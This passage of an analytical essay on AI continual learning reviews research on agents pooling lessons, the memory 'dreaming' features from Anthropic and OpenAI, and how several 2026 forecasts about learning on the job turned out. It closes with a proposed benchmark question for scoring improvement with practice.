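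The ShELL-funded paper *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) tested sharing in simulations. All agents had the same network with fixed random weights. For each task, an agent learned a mask, a pattern that switches parts of the network on or off. An agent starting a task checked how well the others did at it, and copied the best one's mask if that agent was at least 10% ahead. With 16 tasks, groups of 4 and 12 agents reached most performance levels more than 4 and 12 times as fast, respectively, as a single agent. The speed-up was smaller with only 3 tasks.

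In the 16-task test, the groups' lead was largest early on and shrank as the single agent slowly learned everything. Sharing let the groups reach results sooner, but one agent would have reached them anyway. The 3-task test gives some support to Patel's premise that a combined model could go further than any one learner, because 12 agents avoided dead ends that trapped both the single agent and the group of 4.

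In *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) divided 102 image-recognition tasks among 51 agents. Each agent trained a small module for each of its tasks and sent it to all the others. Learning was almost exactly 51 times as fast as with one agent, and each module took less than 2 megabytes to send. But no agent became better at a task than the agent that had trained the module for it. The agents also had to work out which module to use for each image, and their accuracy at this fell from 100% with one task to 87.1% with 102. Ge and colleagues calculate that it would reach zero at around 1,000 tasks if it kept falling at the same rate. A modern language model would choose much better, but a developer with 100,000 copies would also have far more than 1,000 sets of lessons to choose from.

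ShELL's researchers showed that sharing can speed up learning almost in proportion to the number of agents, but under favorable conditions: tasks came with labels during training, agents started from the same network, and a lesson that worked for one agent worked for all. Soltoggio and colleagues still list what to share, and when, as open questions. Agents that broadcast everything may overload one another with repeated information, while agents that share only on request may never receive something useful.

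### Evidence from robots and a shared question set

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a more recent test outside simulators, in which fleets of up to 96 robots pooled their attempts to train one shared model. When a robot failed, the system searched all the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained the model more heavily on what the successful robots had done. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment, but didn't demonstrate any new actions. The success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on robots that had contributed no training data.

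Failures therefore fell from about one in five to one in sixty. With working time per robot held fixed, larger fleets generally did better. But all the robots in a fleet did the same task, so nearly every lesson applied to every robot. And with a 98.3% success rate, even a fleet of a million could add less than two percentage points. The robots had also learned the basics from human experts beforehand. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which describes another fleet, says that training a general-purpose robot model on the fleet's experience without making it less general is an open problem. That problem would have to be solved for an AI to learn every job in the world.

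*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) reports the same kind of speed-up for language-model agents. Ten agents that shared their successes reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, about the same rate a single agent reached after 500 questions. The ten agents answered the same 50 questions in different orders, so one agent's success could directly help all the others.

### What would produce a jump, and how to see it coming

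Pooled learning would cause a jump only if most of the remaining gap in learning efficiency closed in a single step, at a cost low enough for developers to learn from most of what their copies do. The copies would also have to keep finding lessons that are new and useful to other firms, and results would have to arrive within hours or days. The developer would need a way to combine the lessons that keeps rare ones and filters out false ones, and enough customers would have to agree to the pooling. These conditions are related, since a model that learned as well as a person might also be good at filtering out false lessons.

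The rise would be smooth if any of these conditions failed by a wide margin, for example if learning methods improved in stages, as they have so far, or if lessons repeated so much that the exponent was around 0.25. It could also be smooth overall while some jobs changed abruptly. Programming has quick feedback and many similar workplaces, so a jump there wouldn't mean management consulting would soon follow.

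A developer could estimate the exponent early, using the speed-up that Nath and colleagues measured. If $N$ copies reach a given standard $S$ times as fast as one copy does, then

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln S}{\ln N}$$

The ten agents with the shared question set had a speed-up of about 10, so their exponent was about 1. An exponent measured in real jobs would be more useful. A developer could put one group of 10 copies and another of 100 into similar jobs at different firms, pool the lessons within each group, and test each group every few days at firms that had contributed nothing, to see when it reached a set standard. That standard should be well above where the copies started and well below a perfect score. If the group of 10 took 30 days to reach it, the group of 100 would take 3 days with an exponent of 1, about 9 with 0.5, and about 17 with 0.25.

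One such result wouldn't be enough, because returns could diminish with more copies. The developer would have to repeat the comparison with 1,000 copies and then 10,000. If every tenfold increase kept cutting the time by a factor of nearly ten, pooled learning could produce a jump as soon as individual copies learned efficiently. If that factor shrank with each increase, adding copies would produce a smooth rise, and a jump would have to come from a better way of learning.

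## How the predictions that have come due turned out

Six predictions about AI learning from experience have deadlines in 2026. One expired on 1 February, and the other five run until 31 December. The table gives their status on 5 December and whether the verdict depends on which threshold the forecaster meant: A (useful memory between sessions), B (reliable improvement with practice) or C (human-level on-the-job learning).

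| Prediction for 2026 | If it meant A | If it meant B | If it meant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas: solved "in a satisfying way" | true | not shown | false |
| Mowshowitz: skills and context clearly enough | true | not clear | false |
| Patel: labs release something they call continual learning | true, under other names | not shown | false, as he expected |
| Testingthewaters: a small model that keeps learning matches GPT-4 | false | false | false |
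| Cotra: AI plays Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | met | met | met |
| Cotra: AI plays Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | not met by August | not met by August | not met by August |

The last three verdicts are the same in every column because those forecasters set their own criteria.

### What developers released

On 6 May, Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming for Managed Agents, its service for developers who build agents on Claude (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Between jobs, the software reviews an agent's past sessions for patterns, such as repeated mistakes or preferences that a team shares, and rewrites the agent's stored memories. It can also combine lessons from several agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes these changes to memory but does not mention any changes to the model's weights.

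Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. Their original completion rate must have been below 17%, since a higher rate could not rise sixfold. The lessons the agents kept included workarounds for particular file types and tools, which would fit in a short manual. Memory therefore helped the agents a lot, but the result is only weak evidence that they were becoming more skilled.

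OpenAI also calls the process that maintains ChatGPT's memory "dreaming". The first version of that memory, in 2024, mostly saved what users asked it to. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that drew on past chats, and in 2026 it released a much improved version. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the memory of a trip to Singapore is changed to the past tense once the trip is over. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes another update, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's files and Gmail.

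Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of the new memory, scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate over time. The new system removed between a third and a half of the errors in each test. These results are evidence for threshold A because the tests measure whether ChatGPT remembers its user, not whether it gets better at a kind of work.

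S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most deployed systems don't update their weights during use. The clearest exception is Cursor's coding model, Composer, which its developers said in March was being updated every five hours, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. That is more often than the daily updates *AI 2027* predicted for the leading AI company by early 2027, though Cursor's measured gains were only a few percent. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. These could provide one of the outside signs of learning, a product whose weights change separately for each customer.

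There is less evidence about other products. Radical Ventures, an investor in the AI company Writer, says that Writer's models periodically update their weights with recent insights. akimakimov (2026) reports in *AGI Progress Journal* that xAI launched a test version of Grok 4.2 in February with "rapid learning" and weekly improvements. xAI had published no benchmark results at the time.

Google's best-known contributions are research designs. Besides Nested Learning, it published Titans, in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module changes its own weights in response to surprising input. Transformer reported in January that Google also lets customers train small sets of added weights for its Gemini models, but such one-off training doesn't count as continual learning.

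### Whether anyone solved it

Douglas's prediction is true at threshold A, but he can hardly have meant that threshold, because Claude Code already kept notes when he made the prediction. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* (2026) also quotes him as calling it nearly guaranteed that models will be "capable of automating any white-collar job by 2027-2028". If he expected that to happen a year or two after continual learning was solved, threshold B is the natural reading of his prediction for 2026.

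No public result establishes B. On Continual Learning Bench, no system clearly improved on all six tasks, although the leaderboard doesn't yet include the newest models. Anthropic might have a better system that it hasn't released, and Douglas didn't say that the solution had to be public. But two months after Douglas's prediction, Amodei still described learning on the job as a research problem that had a good chance of being solved within a year or two. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, speaking to Sequoia Capital in 2026, also treated it as unsolved.

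In 2025 Anthropic's Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Taylor scored this false. AI did write most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, so Amodei was wrong mainly about the date. Douglas's prediction may also prove too early.

Mowshowitz has a better case than Douglas at threshold B. The main memory products from Anthropic and OpenAI work through stored text, and Harvey's result suggests that this can make an agent much more useful. Mowshowitz may be right about the method, but he predicted that it would be clear within the year that skills and context were enough, and that is still disputed. In June, after dreaming came out, Patel published an essay that called learning on the job the next big breakthrough, and in August he was still writing about continual learning as something to come.

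Patel's prediction came closest to what the companies did. He expected a release that counted as progress without reaching human level, and dreaming fits that description. Only the name is in doubt. Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self-learning agents* (2026) uses "self-learning systems", and OpenAI mostly calls its feature memory, so a strict judge would mark the prediction false unless another major lab used the exact term.

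Smaller companies do use the term "continual learning". Arjun Karanam of the startup Trajectory presented "continual learning" for agents at a Sequoia Capital event, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports on a continual-learning feature from MVTec, which makes machine-vision software for factories. Neither example settles the matter, because Patel was writing about the leading AI labs and a label would be poor evidence of how well a product learns.

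### A small model that would never stop learning

The most specific failed prediction came from *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025), a post by Testingthewaters on the forum LessWrong. The post argued that AI safety researchers were paying too much attention to large language models. A separate line of research aimed to build models that learn as people do, from one continuous stream of experience. Testingthewaters expected that research to produce a small model at GPT-4's level within six months. The model would constantly update its weights, so it would have effectively no context limit.

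The main reason for optimism was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from a small company called Sapient. HRM has two connected networks, a fast one that works out details and a slow one that plans. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, it did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that a new model would meet four criteria before 1 February 2026:

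1. It would not be adapted from a pretrained transformer or trained to imitate a larger pretrained model.
2. It would come from this line of research or take inspiration from it.
3. Its language abilities would equal or surpass GPT-4's.
4. It would have at least 10 times fewer weights than GPT-4, and perhaps 100 times fewer or better.

A model would earn "bonus points" for coming from outside the major labs and for advertising continuous learning. The four criteria therefore did not test the most striking part of the prediction, that a model would improve with practice. A small model with frozen weights could have met all four.

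Commenters on the post found other weaknesses in the prediction. One pointed out that GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion weights, so a model with just under 180 billion would be small enough. Ordinary open models with about 70 billion weights were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4. The prediction was difficult only because the model had to come from this line of research, and the phrase "inspired by" could cover almost anything. Another commenter gave the prediction a 10% chance.

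HRM also looked less remarkable after closer study. Its developers had trained it on the worked examples from the test puzzles, which the rules allowed but which made the result weaker evidence of general ability. ARC Prize, which runs the test, then found that an ordinary transformer did about as well in HRM's place. After seeing that analysis and GPT-5's strong performance as an agent, Testingthewaters thought the predictions less likely to come true but still considered the line of research worrying.

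*Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025), a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, set firmer criteria. It required a model based mainly on HRM, with fewer than 100 billion weights, that beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks both had taken. Traders put the chance at 9% in October 2025.

Taylor marked the prediction false in early January 2026, and Testingthewaters replied that it still had a month to run. No known model met the criteria by the deadline. The closest was probably a model Tandon and colleagues described in December, which updates some of its weights as it reads. But its largest version had 3 billion weights, and they tested it on predicting text and finding details in it, a much narrower range of abilities than GPT-4's.

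Three months after the deadline, Sapient (2026) released HRM-Text, a language model with 1.15 billion weights, about 1,500 times fewer than GPT-4 is rumored to have. Sapient trained it on about 40 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 36 trillion for the other models in its tests, and reports that it competes with models several times its size on reasoning. The results support the idea that this kind of model can learn from less training data, but they don't show that it matches GPT-4 or learns while in use.

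A single failed prediction made at 75% doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because one in four such predictions should fail. But the result does favor the commenter who gave 10% over Testingthewaters, by odds of 3.6 to 1, because the commenter had put 90% on failure and Testingthewaters had put 25% on it.

### Pokémon and the ten-year-old

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published on the blog Planned Obsolescence ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. Two concern video games, which she considers a good test of whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours.

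The easier prediction was that AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Developers could not train the model specially for the game or give it more help through the surrounding software than an existing project called Claude Plays Pokemon did. In a review on 13 August, Cotra judged that AI had met this standard. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from what a ten-year-old would need.

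She also compared computing power. She estimated that a child's brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second and that a leading model uses about $4\times10^{11}$ per token. For Fable to use as much computing as the child over the same 50 hours, it would have had to process

$$\frac{10^{15}}{4\times10^{11}} = 2{,}500 \text{ tokens a second}$$

At 100 tokens a second, it would have used a twenty-fifth as much. Cotra concluded that Claude seemed to learn the game significantly more efficiently than the child did.

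That conclusion goes too far. The comparison leaves out the computing used to train Fable. People have also been writing guides to Pokémon for decades, and FireRed is a remake of Pokémon Red, so the model probably knew a great deal about the game before it started. Fable played as well as a child but may not have learned as much during those 50 hours.

Pokémon also stores much of the player's progress in the game itself. A player who forgets how she won a battle still has the badge and the stronger team. Playing it would therefore be fairly weak evidence for threshold B even if Fable had never read about Pokémon.

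### Slay the Spire 2

Cotra's harder prediction avoids both problems. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game that came out in 2026, so there was less about it for a model to memorize. Each attempt starts from the beginning, so a rising win rate has to come mostly from what the player has learned. She gave a 20% chance that AI would win as often as a top player, without special training or guides. The January version allowed "some time" to learn the game. In August she stated that the AI would have to match a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, after a comparable amount of practice.

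The best evidence Cotra had in August came from a project called Agentic STS, whose agents won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. Their true win rate at the higher level could still be as much as 13%, but she expected a top player to do far better than that after 50 hours. The agents also relied on software built specially for the game, which her rules exclude, but they probably had less practice than she allowed. She guessed that more practice would help but wouldn't make them as good as the best human players.

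The latest ARC-AGI-3 scores show that AI has since become much better at learning small unfamiliar games. But those games are short, whereas Slay the Spire 2 would test whether lessons from the first attempt still help in the hundredth. A newer model could still meet Cotra's prediction before 31 December, which would be good evidence of improvement with practice, though in only one kind of activity.

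In August Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones on her list 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, mostly because of mathematics. By contrast, most of the predictions for 2025 that Taylor scored had overestimated progress, though she noted that people who expect little progress are less likely to make memorable predictions. Neither record is much evidence about continual learning in particular. AI can do well in mathematics, Cotra's fastest category, without remembering last month's work.

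### A question that two judges would score alike

Forecasting questions about continual learning often leave the main term undefined. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2026) includes "a significant advance in continual learning". Its creator explained that a model should remember facts and skills over a long period "like a human" and avoid the worst memory errors of current agents. One trader brought up a benchmark, and another asked how high its scores would have to be, which the rules don't specify.

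Manifold's question *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* resolves yes only if there is a conceptual breakthrough, so improvement that comes only from making models larger doesn't count. Traders gave it a 40% chance in October 2025. If larger models became excellent at using their notes, as Mowshowitz expects, the first question could resolve yes and this one no.

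Douglas's prediction could become a question about threshold B with a later deadline: *By 31 December 2027, will an AI system on general sale improve with 60 working days of practice in at least four of five office jobs?* Two judges would need the following rules.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Five firms, one each in insurance claims, bookkeeping, customer refunds, contract review and software repair, supply 1,000 unpublished past cases each. A program can check every answer. |
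| Practice time | The system works on the first 600 cases in date order, ten a day for 60 working days. It gets the correct answers each evening. |
| Test | It then works on the other 400 cases with learning switched off and no feedback. |
| Control run | A fresh copy takes the same test on the same day, with the same original model, tools, company manual and computing limit, but nothing stored or trained during practice. |
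| Passing score | Normalized gain is at least 0.25 in four of the five jobs, and the practiced system's score on 400 fixed general tasks is at most five percentage points below the fresh copy's. |
| Deadline | An evaluator with no stake in the product publishes the full results by 31 December 2027. If nobody has run the test by then, the question is void. |

"On general sale" would mean that any business could buy the system without applying for access, a condition that would have excluded dreaming at its launch. Both copies get the company manual, so the system can't show a gain just by looking up the firm's existing written rules.

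The large test makes it less likely that chance determines the result. If the fresh copy gets 60% of the cases right, a gain of 0.25 would mean the practiced copy gets 70%. With 400 cases, that difference is about three times the typical error from chance, but with 100 cases it would be only one and a half times.

The bar is not far above what AI systems have shown so far. In Continual Learning Bench, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 reached a gain of 0.25 on three of six tasks. A system taking the test could learn through notes, longer context or changes to its weights, and the evaluator would report which it used. If it passed with frozen weights, that would be the clear result Mowshowitz predicted, though up to a year late.

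A version for threshold C would also need human participants. The evaluator could pick 20 white-collar occupations at random from an official list, so that developers couldn't prepare for them, and hire ten newcomers for each. The newcomers would get the same cases and feedback as the AI over the same 60 days and could ask colleagues for help. The AI would pass if it matched the median newcomer's final score in every occupation. For work like Patel's video editing, which has no correct answer, clients would have to choose between human and AI versions without knowing which was which. The rules would have to set the number of clients and the winning margin before anyone started work.
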